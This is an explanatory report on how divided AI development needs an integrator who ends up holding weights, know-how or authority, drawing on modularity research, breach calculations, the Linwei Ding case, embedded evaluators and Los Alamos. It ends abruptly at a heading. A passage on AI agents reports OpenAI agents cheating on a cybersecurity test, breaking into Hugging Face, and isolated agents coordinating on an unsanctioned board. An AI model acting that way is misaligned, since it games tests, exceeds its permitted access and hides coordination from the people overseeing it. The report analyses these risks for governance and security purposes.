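# The integrator problem when AI development is split among many organizations

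## What an integrator is and why the role is hard to divide

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and single companies build nearly all of them. Dividing the work is one way to keep any organization from holding such a capability alone. One organization supplies the data, another writes the code, another runs the computers and another tests the result. But someone still has to combine these parts into a working system, and this integrator tends to end up with everything the planners wanted to keep apart. This report calls this the integrator problem, though no established literature uses that name. The argument for taking it seriously comes partly from theories of how people divide technical work, and partly from projects that had to divide it, including the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos and the US missile programmes.

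### A project with four performers

An AI development programme might have four performers, organizations that each carry out one assigned part. A data firm collects and cleans text, a code firm writes the training program, a compute firm runs it on its machines, and an evaluator tests the resulting model. The planners make each part a compartment, so only people who need its information for their task can see it. They also write interfaces, which are agreed descriptions of what one part must give another, so that each side can work without seeing inside the other.

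On paper, a fifth party has little to do. The text arrives in the agreed format, the machines run the training program on it, and the run produces a file of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has all the weights and the model's design can run the model. The evaluator asks the model questions and reports a score.

Suppose the model is bad at arithmetic. The text may contain too few worked sums, the program may split long numbers awkwardly before the model sees them, a faulty machine may have been corrupting calculations, or the evaluator's answer key may have errors. Each performer checks its own compartment against the interface and reports no fault. All four may be right, because the fault can lie in a combination. For example, the same text would have been fine if the program had split numbers differently. The integrator's job is to find such faults by comparing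 the text, the program, the machine logs and the test questions. After a year of this work, the integrator knows how to build the model, whether or not anyone planned it.

### Three things the integrator may hold

In this example, "the whole" is three things: the finished system (the model's weights and design), the know-how to build it again, and the authority to change or release it.

Model weights and know-how leak in different ways. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed over 100 specialists about how a US government-backed project to build AI far beyond human ability might work. They write that an adversary who steals a model's weights immediately erases the developer's lead in base training. Know-how can leak without any theft of files. They describe algorithmic secrets, worth billions of dollars and months of experiments, that one expert could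 explain to another in ten minutes. Many of their sources are anonymous and parts of the text are redacted, so outsiders can't check the particular incidents. The distinction doesn't depend on those incidents, because someone has to copy weights from known machines, while people carry know-how in their heads when they leave work.

A thief can't copy a director's authority to approve a release unless that authority takes the form of a password or signing key. The people who grant authority can also revoke it, which nobody can do with a copied file or a learned method.

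Different parties can also hold each of the three. In the example, the weights are on the compute firm's machines, whatever the contracts state about ownership. The integrator may know how to make another model without ever keeping a copy of the weights. A board of directors may have the sole right to release the model but understand nothing about how it works. So a project can solve the problem for one of the three without solving it for the others.

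### Splitting, rotating and supervising

Splitting the integrator's role means dividing it among several holders so that none has all of it. Authority is fairly easy to split. A two-person rule, under which two authorized people must approve or carry out a sensitive action together, is an old method that takes few resources. A threshold scheme can split the finished system by requiring at least a set number of holders from a larger group to act together. Know-how is hard to split because finding a fault can require one team to see all the parts at once, as with the arithmetic fault in the example.

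Rotating the role means handing it to someone new after a term. This limits how long anyone holds the authority, since the outgoing integrator gives up the passwords and the right to sign. It does little to limit access to the finished system unless the project can be sure that the outgoing integrator kept no copy. Rotation also makes know-how harder to contain, because every former integrator leaves with what they learned.

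Supervision leaves one integrator in place while a second party watches, with the power to object or stop the work. The supervisor must see some of the work to be useful, but the more it sees, the closer the project comes to having two integrators.

How far any of this can work depends on how much an integrator needs to know, and two traditions of thought disagree about that.

### The case for an ignorant integrator

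The optimistic tradition comes from software engineering. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program among programmers. The program takes lines of text and produces every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. It then lists all the shifts in alphabetical order. A good programmer could write it in a week or two, but Parnas treated it as a large project to see how each division would affect the people working on it.

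The conventional division followed the order of processing. One module read the text, one made the shifts, one alphabetized, one printed, and a master control module ran the others in turn. These modules worked from shared tables in memory, so the people writing them had to know the tables' layout. In the alternative division, each module hid a design decision from the others. Only the line-storage module depended on how the characters were stored in memory. Every other module got a character from it by specifying the line, word and position.

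Parnas then compared how the two designs handled decisions that were likely to change. If the designers stopped packing four characters into each unit of memory, they would have to rewrite every module in the conventional design but only one in the alternative. The conventional design also requires the groups to work out the table formats together, which is a large part of the job. Under the alternative, they need only agree on the names of some functions and the kinds of values these take, so they can start working independently much earlier. Parnas also made what he called a subjective judgement that the conventional design would "only be comprehensible as a whole".

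Baldwin and Clark carried this thinking well beyond programming in *Design Rules* (2000). They call a system modular if people can split it into smaller parts with only weak points of integration between them. *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (Brusoni and Prencipe, 2001) summarizes two stronger positions, then criticizes them. Sanchez and Mahoney held that once designers fully specify the interfaces, separate firms can develop the parts independently, and the organization will come to look like the product. Arora and colleagues held that knowledge itself comes in modules, which a firm can buy and combine.

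If that is right, the integrator in the example could have the authority, and perhaps the weights, with almost no know-how. It would keep the list of interfaces and plug in whatever the performers deliver.

Parnas's paper gives some reasons for doubt. The division into data, training and testing is largely a division by processing steps, which Parnas warned against. It has the consequences he described. A new way of splitting text into pieces could mean new work for the data firm, the code firm and perhaps the evaluator, all at once. A better division might exist, but writing four contracts does not by itself produce one. Decisions that affect more than one module also have to come before the independent work starts, and whoever makes them has already had to think about the whole. Even a careful designer can reveal more about a module than the others need to know. Parnas found that the circular-shift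 module in his preferred design specified the order of the shifts, which the other modules did not need to know, and he called this a design error.

A deeper limit is that good interfaces can keep the know-how separate and still give the complete finished system to whoever collects the output. Parnas hid design decisions to make a program easier to change and understand, not to stop anyone from obtaining the program. He points out that the two designs might produce identical running programs, and that a tool might merge the routines for efficiency until the boundaries between modules are no longer clear in the final code. Ordinary model weights are an extreme case, because the file has no boundary between the data firm's contribution and the code firm's.

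### Firms that know more than they make

The pessimistic tradition comes from the study of firms that build complicated products from other firms' parts. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) studied aircraft engine control systems in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*. Their main claim is that buying a part and buying the knowledge behind it are separate decisions. A firm may stop making a component and still need people who understand it, so it has to know more than its own production requires.

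They give two causes. The technologies inside a product improve at different speeds, so a part that worked with the parts around it last year may not work with them now, and someone has to notice and redesign the interface. Parts also affect one another in ways that the interface's designers did not predict.

Cars illustrate the second cause. Brusoni and Prencipe draw on work by Sako and Murray, who observed that noise and vibration at a given speed depend on subtle links between the body, the chassis, the engine and the drive-train. Suppliers who are each expert in their own part may therefore deliver components that do not make a workable car when combined, the same kind of problem as the arithmetic fault in the running example. For this reason, carmakers keep engineers who understand components that the company no longer makes.

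While hard disk drives were modular, Fujitsu bought many components from outside, as its competitors did. Then a new kind of reading head made the parts of a drive much more dependent on one another. Chesbrough and Kusunoki, whose research Brusoni and Prencipe retell, attribute Fujitsu's success with the new drives to its continued spending on knowledge of the whole system. Competitors that had organized themselves around separate parts no longer knew enough to put the new drives together.

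This know-how also brings authority. In *The Limits to Specialization*, a case study of engineering design, Brusoni (2005) finds that networks of suppliers need a knowledge-integrating firm even when the product is modular. That firm's wide technical competence gives it the "authority" to propose and carry out solutions. The planners of a divided AI project may reserve every important decision for a board, but if only the integrator can tell the board why the model fails and what would fix it, the board will mostly approve what the integrator proposes.

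Mukai (2014), in *Technological Change from Analog to Digital Aircraft Engine Control System*, disputes the aircraft-engine evidence. He argues that digital techniques entered engine controls gradually and before the period in which Brusoni and colleagues place the change. By his account, engines advanced in the 1960s and 1970s, controls in the 1980s, and engines again in the 1990s. He concludes that neither the pace of change nor the predictability of the links explains why the ties between the firms loosened. This is a serious objection to the causal explanation in the engine case, but a weaker one to the observation that integrating firms keep surplus knowledge, which the car and disk-drive cases support separately.

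### When each view holds

Brusoni and Prencipe argue that whether a product needs an integrator depends on how fast its component technologies change and how predictably its parts interact.

| Component technology | Interactions between parts | Arrangement that suits it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes slowly | Predictable | Separate firms trading on a market, with no systems integrator | Personal computers |
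| Changes fast | Predictable | A loose network led by an integrator | Drug development with biotechnology firms |
| Changes slowly | Unpredictable | A loose network led by an integrator | Cars |
| Changes fast | Unpredictable | A single firm, or suppliers tied closely to one | Mobile phone systems |

Parnas, along with Baldwin and Clark, describes the top row best. Someone assembling a personal computer can buy a disk and a memory board that fit standard sockets without learning how either works. In the bottom row, even a well-informed integrator is not enough, and the advice is to stop dividing the work.

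The interfaces in the four-performer project differ in how easily they can be specified. The link between the code firm and the compute firm is fairly settled, since developers already rent computing power on a market. The evaluator can put questions to a model without seeing inside it. The links between the data and the training program are much harder to specify in advance, and methods on both sides change quickly. Harris and Harris report that most of the specialists they consulted doubted that government could run a frontier AI project day to day, on the grounds that the field is too fast-paced and unpredictable. That point was about management, but speed and unpredictability are also the two conditions of the bottom row.

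The integrator could probably do its job without knowing how the compute firm runs its buildings, and perhaps without knowing how the evaluator writes its questions, but it would need to know both the data and the code. Planners who separate the data from the code anyway can expect slow repairs, or an integrator who gradually learns both.

This may change. According to Chesbrough and Kusunoki, the interactions between parts are poorly understood when a technology is young but later settle into industry standards, and then separate firms can take over. Products can also move the other way. *Digital Innovation and the Division of Innovative Labor* found that at US carmakers, digital control systems, which tie together components across the whole car, made the division of innovative work between firms less predictable.

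### A breach calculation

Even if a project can split, rotate or supervise the role, it still has to consider how each remedy affects the risk of theft. In a hypothetical project, an outside attacker has a 5% chance of breaching any given holder over the project's life, and breaches are independent of each other.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that an attacker gets the whole |
|---|---|---|
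| One integrator | 0.05 | 5% |
| An integrator and a supervisor who sees everything | 1 − 0.95² | 9.75% |
| Four successive integrators who each keep the knowledge | 1 − 0.95⁴ | 18.5% |
| Two halves, both of which the attacker must take | 0.05² | 0.25% |

If n people or organizations each hold the whole, the attacker needs only one of them, and the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for a single holder. If the attacker must take k separate pieces, the chance is pᵏ. Supervision and rotation can add holders of the whole, while splitting removes them. The best and worst rows differ by a factor of more than seventy.

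The table leaves out a drawback of splitting. The attacker has a 9.75% chance of reaching at least one half, and an attacker who can destroy a half can stop the project. A threshold scheme reduces this risk. If any two of three holders can act, the chance of theft is about 0.7%, and the project survives the loss of one share.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that break-ins are independent. If the same break-in would always expose every holder, because they share an administrator or a piece of software, then all four rows become 5%. Even a 1% chance of a shared failure that exposes both halves raises the 0.25% to roughly 1.2%. The calculation also assumes that the halves stay apart. If the project joins them on one machine whenever someone uses the model, the risk returns to the figure in the first row for as long as that machine holds both halves.

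The risk also need not be 5% for every holder. Davidson and Hadshar, who compare one Western project to build artificial general intelligence with several competing ones, note that a single project might attract more serious attacks, and attract them earlier. They add that some kinds of exposure grow with the number of security systems, while others grow with the number of people and buildings. Half a system may be worth much less to a thief than a complete one, so a large integrator widely known to hold the whole system may face a risk far above 5%.

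The table's biggest omission is misuse by the integrator. It counts only the risk from outsiders, while supervision exists mainly to prevent misuse by insiders. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the integrator misuses the whole, independent of any breach, and that misuse is as bad as theft. Adding a supervisor who sees everything and never misuses it then lowers the total risk only if that supervisor would stop more than 47% of misuses. If the chance of misuse is 5%, the same as the chance of a breach, the supervisor would have to stop every misuse to keep the total risk from rising. This is a good argument for supervisors who can work from logs and approvals, without their own copy of the weights or a full account of the method. They add less risk of a breach, though they may also catch less misuse.

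Multiplying each holder's risk of theft does not give the risk of collusion. Two people who each hold half can combine their halves, and the chance that they do depends on whether they share an employer or an interest, not on how well each guards against theft.

### Who would do the assembling

People who propose large AI projects have written much more about who should fund and oversee them than about who would put the model together. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up a programme like the Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, report this recommendation and argue against it. They think secret, centralized development would concentrate power and damage public trust, and they prefer something like the Apollo programme,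 with federal money for varied research, safety work, shared data and energy supply. They don't say who would put the model together, but if private companies kept building the models under such a programme, each would presumably remain its own integrator.

Harris and Harris are more definite about a centralized project. They expect that if a single department oversees it, that department will have to be the Department of Energy, but the existing AI laboratories would supply the know-how to build the system. Government would supervise from a high level and closely watch security, control of the AI and the project's chain of command. Harris and Harris also want safeguards like those of the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group can use the system unchecked, which amounts to splitting the authority. They leave open whether one laboratory or several merged ones would build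 the system.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries with real AI resources that cannot keep up with the United States and China on their own pool their computing power, researchers and data. The project would be "semi-distributed", with a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states. Top researchers need to work together in sufficient numbers, and concentrated computing still performs somewhat better. Both are reasons to assemble the system at a few sites. An appointed leadership would run the work with some autonomy, overseen by the member states. The founding members would decide later whether to license the models, run them through a central body or release them openly, so it remains unsettled who would have authority over the finished system.

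Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralizing AI development in one project, rather than splitting it among several, would do more harm than good because it concentrates power, though they stress how unsure they are. They suggest that if there were a single project, many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. That would spread the use of the assembled system, but the project would still train the original model. They also warn that such arrangements would depend on policy, which a project with enormous power could reverse.

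AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* contains the thought experiment closest to the four-performer example. It imagines an AI industry with one company at each stage: one makes the chips, one maintains operating systems, one collects training data, one trains base models and one fine-tunes them. If the technology began to look dangerous, any of the five could slow the others down, because they would have no competitor to turn to, although probably none could stop development completely. The thought experiment is about slowing AI down, and it does not settle whether this division would keep the whole system out of one company's hands. The company that trains the base model would have its weights, and the company that fine-tunes it would too, unless it had to work through a service that the trainer controlled.

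## Inside a frontier AI developer: who sees the whole model project

A frontier developer is usually its own integrator. One company gathers the text, writes the training program, owns or rents the machines and runs most of the tests, so the four performers in the earlier example are departments of a single firm. These departments don't share everything with one another, so how well they cope with partial knowledge gives some idea of how well four separate organizations would.

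### From trial runs to release

A large language model learns by predicting text. The training program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how bad these predictions are by averaging −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means a typical p of e⁻², or about 14%. After each batch of text, the program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

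Developers can't afford to repeat the largest run, so they begin with small ones. *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, whose author worked on the open model Tülu 3, recommends experimenting on the smallest model that gives a reliable signal. A team uses the small runs to fit a scaling law, a curve that relates loss to computing power, and then uses the curve to predict how the largest run will go.

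The choice of data mixture depends on these predictions. In an invented example, a team tries one mixture made mostly of web pages and another with more books and code, and scores both on the same test text. The fitted loss is 1.9 + 0.6/C^0.1 for the web mixture and 1.8 + 0.8/C^0.1 for the book mixture, where C is computing power in multiples of the smallest trial.

| Computing power (C) | Loss, web mixture | Loss, book mixture |
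|---|---|---|
| 1 (small trial) | 2.50 | 2.60 |
| 100 (large trial) | 2.28 | 2.30 |
| 10,000 (main run) | 2.14 | 2.12 |

The web mixture does better in both trials and worse in the main run, because the curves cross at 1,024 times the scale of the smallest trial. A data firm that saw only the trial scores would deliver the wrong text. To choose well, someone has to know the scores and the main run's computing budget, and trust the code that produced the scores. That person could choose between the two mixtures without knowing what is in them, but finding a third that beats both is hard without that knowledge.

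Next comes pretraining, the main run, which uses most of the text. A developer makes only a few such runs a year, and every improvement its researchers find has to go into one of them or wait. Interconnects argues that a company can easily add people to collect data or write tests, but that it seems impossible to spread the final decisions on architecture (the model's design) and data over more people. Companies may do plenty of good small-scale research and still fail to produce leading models because of "not being able to put it together". The essay draws on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier laboratories, so outsiders can't check its claims company by company. Still, its argument fits the findings about aircraft engines and cars, where the firm that assembled the product needed knowledge beyond the parts it made itself.

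After pretraining, the model can continue a text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to follow them with a much smaller set of chosen examples and graded answers. The research institute Ai2 worked on Tülu 3, a post-training project with more than 20 authors, from mid-July to November 2024. The team ran about 80% of its experiments on a model with 8 billion weights, most of the rest at 70 billion and a handful at 405 billion. It evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) on roughly ten tests. Examples that improve a model's arithmetic may make its writing worse, so somebody had to compare the data with all the scores at once. Frontier laboratories aim at hundreds of tests, and according to Interconnects, the best way to do this at their scale is far from settled.

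Ai2 started its post-training from the Llama 3.1 weights, which Meta had trained and published, and did not need Meta's training text or machines. A second organization with different know-how can therefore do the post-training, though both organizations will then have the complete weights.

Evaluation is easier to hand to a separate organization, except when a score looks too good. The test questions may have been in the training text, and the model may have memorized the answers. To check, either the developer has to let the evaluator search its training data or the evaluator has to give the developer its questions, so one of them must share material it wanted to keep private.

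The final decision is whether to release the model. It requires test results and a judgement about safeguards, but no access to the training data or the code. A board or two people under a two-person rule can make this decision, but they will still depend on what the integrator tells them. Release also puts more copies of the weights on the machines that serve users.

### Tracing a jump in the loss

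During the main training run, hardware is the part most likely to fail visibly. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Most of the interruptions came from hardware problems, and a technician can replace a failed chip without knowing anything about the training text.

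A jump in the loss is harder to deal with because the run carries on. Suppose the loss has been near 2.1 for days and then climbs to 4 within a few minutes. The cause may be thousands of pages of garbled text in the current batches, an engineer's change to how the program adjusts the weights, or a chip that is returning wrong numbers without reporting an error. The person tracing the jump can replay the run from the last checkpoint before it, with one thing changed.

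| Replay from the last good checkpoint | If the jump disappears, suspect |
|---|---|
| Same text and program, different machines | A faulty machine |
| Same text and machines, older version of the program | A recent change to the code |
| Same program and machines, skipping the latest text | The text, or its effect on the weights at that moment |

The last row describes a real case. When the loss jumped during training of Google's model PaLM, Chowdhery and colleagues (2022) restarted from an earlier checkpoint and skipped a few hundred batches. They then trained on the skipped batches from a different checkpoint, and the loss didn't jump. The text caused trouble only in combination with the model's weights at one point in the run, so a data firm that inspected it would have found nothing wrong.

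The tracer doesn't need to read the text or the code for any of these replays. A divided project could give the tracer only the power to order replays, and in many cases that would be enough to identify which performer should look for the fault. A divided project is therefore better off than it seemed from the arithmetic example.

However, a two-hour replay on 16,384 GPUs takes 32,768 GPU-hours, or about $65,000 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, and the main run is paused in the meantime. An engineer might instead read the latest batches or the last few code changes in ten minutes. Faults like PaLM's also can't be handed to any single performer. A company under time pressure therefore has good reason to let the tracer look at everything, and someone who has traced fifty jumps knows a great deal about which combinations to avoid.

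### Compartments inside AI companies

Developers restrict what their own staff know. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said the company shares each method for making training more efficient only with the people who need to know about it. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI staff working on the model o1 had to check that colleagues were part of the project before discussing it in shared office space.

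Weights are easier to restrict than methods. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on protecting models, says that most work in the laboratories wouldn't require direct read access to the frontier model's full weights. He expects the strictest protections to apply only to small groups who work directly on such models. A researcher can run a small experiment, or query the large model through an internal service, without being able to copy the weights.

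The same separation interferes with the work when it is applied to know-how. Interconnects advises training teams to avoid information silos, since people need to build quickly on what those around them have found. It recommends letting teams work apart only where they don't need to design their parts together. For instance, one team can refine a model's character while another works on training algorithms, but engineers who build tools for the next generation of models have to talk to the researchers. On this account, a developer can keep many people out of the project's core but can't easily divide the core itself, because whoever settles the final design has to know about every method that goes into it.

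Staff also share information across compartments in ordinary conversation. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) recounts that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. Planners who restrict access to files may forget that staff discuss the contents, and a company's messaging system can collect information that file permissions were meant to keep separate.

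### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The criminal case *United States v. Linwei Ding* describes one insider and one compartment in unusual detail. Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google limited access to the material at issue to employees whose duties related to it. Ding was one of those employees, and he took material that his job gave him access to.

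Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. Prosecutors later put the total at 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They sorted the alleged trade secrets into seven categories. Three covered Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and the machines and software around them. Two covered its GPU systems, and two covered a network card that moves data quickly between machines.

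The seven categories covered know-how about computing, which is a single performer's part of the project. None consisted of model weights, training text or a recipe for training a model. Under the three-part definition of the whole, the charges therefore involved no finished AI system and no authority to change or release one. Ding came much closer to having all of the computing know-how, because the documents described the chips, the machines that hold them, the network between the machines and the software that runs thousands of chips as one computer. The compute firm's own integrator would know roughly the same things.

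Ding's companies planned to use it that way. He founded a startup in China to build software for managing AI computing clusters. One of its documents mentioned experience with Google's "ten-thousand-card" platform and said the company would "replicate and upgrade" it. He told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputing products. At trial, his lawyer argued that the papers had little value alone, comparing them to "a single puzzle piece" and attributing the value to the billions of dollars Google had spent on infrastructure (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). She was probably right that nobody could build a Google data centre from the documents alone, but they could have saved someone with money and chips years of trial and error.

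The defence also contended that a wide range of Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury convicted Ding anyway. If the claim was accurate, Google restricted access to these documents but still gave it to a great many people.

Google also had an inexpensive form of supervision, in which its systems logged file transfers and checked for suspicious ones. Ding copied text into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. Google noticed only when he uploaded more files in December 2023, and he then signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented his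 startup at an investor conference. Its investigators then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, evidence of which had been in the logs for over a year and a half.

In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence "merely suggested" an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions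 five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

### AI agents that work across compartments

Ding was a person with one job and one set of permissions. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with their own tools and accounts, now do much of the same kind of work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It has also said that about 30,000 agents run at once.

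These figures come from Anthropic, and its own models made the ratings behind the 26%. An agent may also write thousands of lines to carry out a design that a person chose, so a large share of the code doesn't necessarily mean a large share of the decisions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusions. METR (2026) criticized the size of the staff survey, the wording of its questions and Anthropic's argument from it. That criticism concerns an earlier document and doesn't show that the August figure is wrong.

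What the agents can access matters more to the integrator problem than how much they write. AI Frontiers observed in 2025 that internal AI systems increasingly had access to company codebases and training infrastructure. An entry on the summary site Feedbagel, *How Anthropic contains Claude's expanding access across its products*, quotes Anthropic as saying that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that "today that level of access is routine". Such access is a form of authority over a running system, but it doesn't imply that any agent can read the training text or copy the weights. Anthropic's figures also don't show how many agents can see more than one compartment.

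An AI agent asked to trace the jump in the loss would need to look at the text, the code and the machines together, as a human engineer would. It would be a safer integrator in one respect, because the company can delete the agent's working notes when the job is done. Rotating the role among agents therefore need not spread know-how as it does among people.

That advantage depends on which agent records the company keeps. Agents are more useful when they can read notes from earlier jobs, and a developer may store agents' transcripts to find mistakes or train the next model. A shared store of notes from agents in every compartment would put the integrator's know-how in writing. Whoever administers the agents' accounts could also send an agent into any compartment, and would become an integrator without needing to understand the work.

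Isolation between agents can also fail. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how OpenAI's internal agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. These agents were taking a test rather than building a model, but a developer that uses separate agents to keep compartments apart is relying on the kind of barrier that failed.

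As a rough estimate, if each of 30,000 agents could access the whole project, and an attacker had an independent one-in-a-million chance of taking control of each one, the chance of at least one breach would be about 3%. Most agents presumably have much narrower access, which would make this figure too high. But agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses, so a trick that works on one may work on thousands.

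### Outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the same pledge for his company. METR had already tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and could read the models' raw written reasoning. The pledges went further because evaluators would work inside the companies.

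By mid-October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. Zvi Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* on his blog, thezvi.

| Evaluator | What it may see | Main limits |
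|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Six people for four months; limits on publishing what employees say |
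| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from the largest reinforcement learning run | That run only, in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Access like an employee's is limited, because most employees see only part of the project. METR's team at Anthropic sees about as much as the risk assessors, who don't choose the architecture or the data. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers, though the company may share it after internal approval when the stakes justify this. Without the architecture, the team knows a lot about the model's behaviour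 but lacks one of the main things it would need to rebuild the model. METR's other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects, can't see the embedded team's work. These rules make it less likely that METR becomes a second organization that sees the whole project.

The drawback is that the public has to take more on trust. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can demand redactions within narrow categories, and METR can object to them in public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which bears directly on how much of the work agents now do, METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers. Readers can therefore see what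 METR concluded but can't retrace why. This may be unavoidable, since evidence on how a developer speeds up its research is also know-how that rivals would want.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubts that six people can audit a frontier laboratory, because he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. A small team can still find serious problems if it picks a narrow target. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

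The evaluators' methods are also immature. Researchers told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that test results often fail to predict how a system will behave outside the test, and that this gets worse as evaluations move from single models to groups of agents. Evaluators may lack independence too, because the companies choose them. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already had a joint business group. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

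Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's four choices but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. The engagements are short, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. In October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for what it described as violations of its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the dispute shows a practical problem with supervising a compartmentalized company. The evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and an employee who is unsure what the rules allow will probably say less.

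Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assignments cover what the models do in training, in tests and in internal use, and whether the company's monitoring would catch bad behaviour. They don't cover which people or agents at OpenAI can copy the weights, combine the compartments or change a model before release. METR's right to publish on Anthropic's practices might let it examine those questions at Anthropic.

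## Los Alamos: the assembly site of the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, and a US commission has proposed it as a model for AI. The project compartmentalized almost all of its work but had to relax this separation at Los Alamos, where the separate pieces were combined.

General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers took charge of the project in September 1942. A bomb needed either plutonium or uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the uranium-235, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, made the plutonium. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, was the integrator because it designed and assembled the bombs.

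In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and wrote that each person should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history by the National Counterintelligence Center, quotes this passage and describes how the Army applied the rule. Regulations put employees into small teams and forbade them to inspect or discuss other teams' work. Managers divided up blueprints so that nobody could learn much from one set, and told suppliers not to make and assemble an item in the same place. Workers at one Oak Ridge plant received a plausible but false account of what they were producing. Groves believed the rule also made people more efficient, because it kept their curiosity from distracting them from the project.

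Groves largely controlled what Los Alamos could learn from the other sites, because nobody could travel between sites without his permission. The Nuclear Museum describes him as the only person who knew about the entire project. That is probably too strong, since Vannevar Bush, who oversaw the government's wartime science, knew enough to brief congressional leaders on it in 1944. Los Alamos knew how to design the bombs and held the finished ones for a time, but it couldn't make its own uranium-235 or plutonium and had no authority to decide whether to use a bomb.

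### Why bomb design moved to one laboratory

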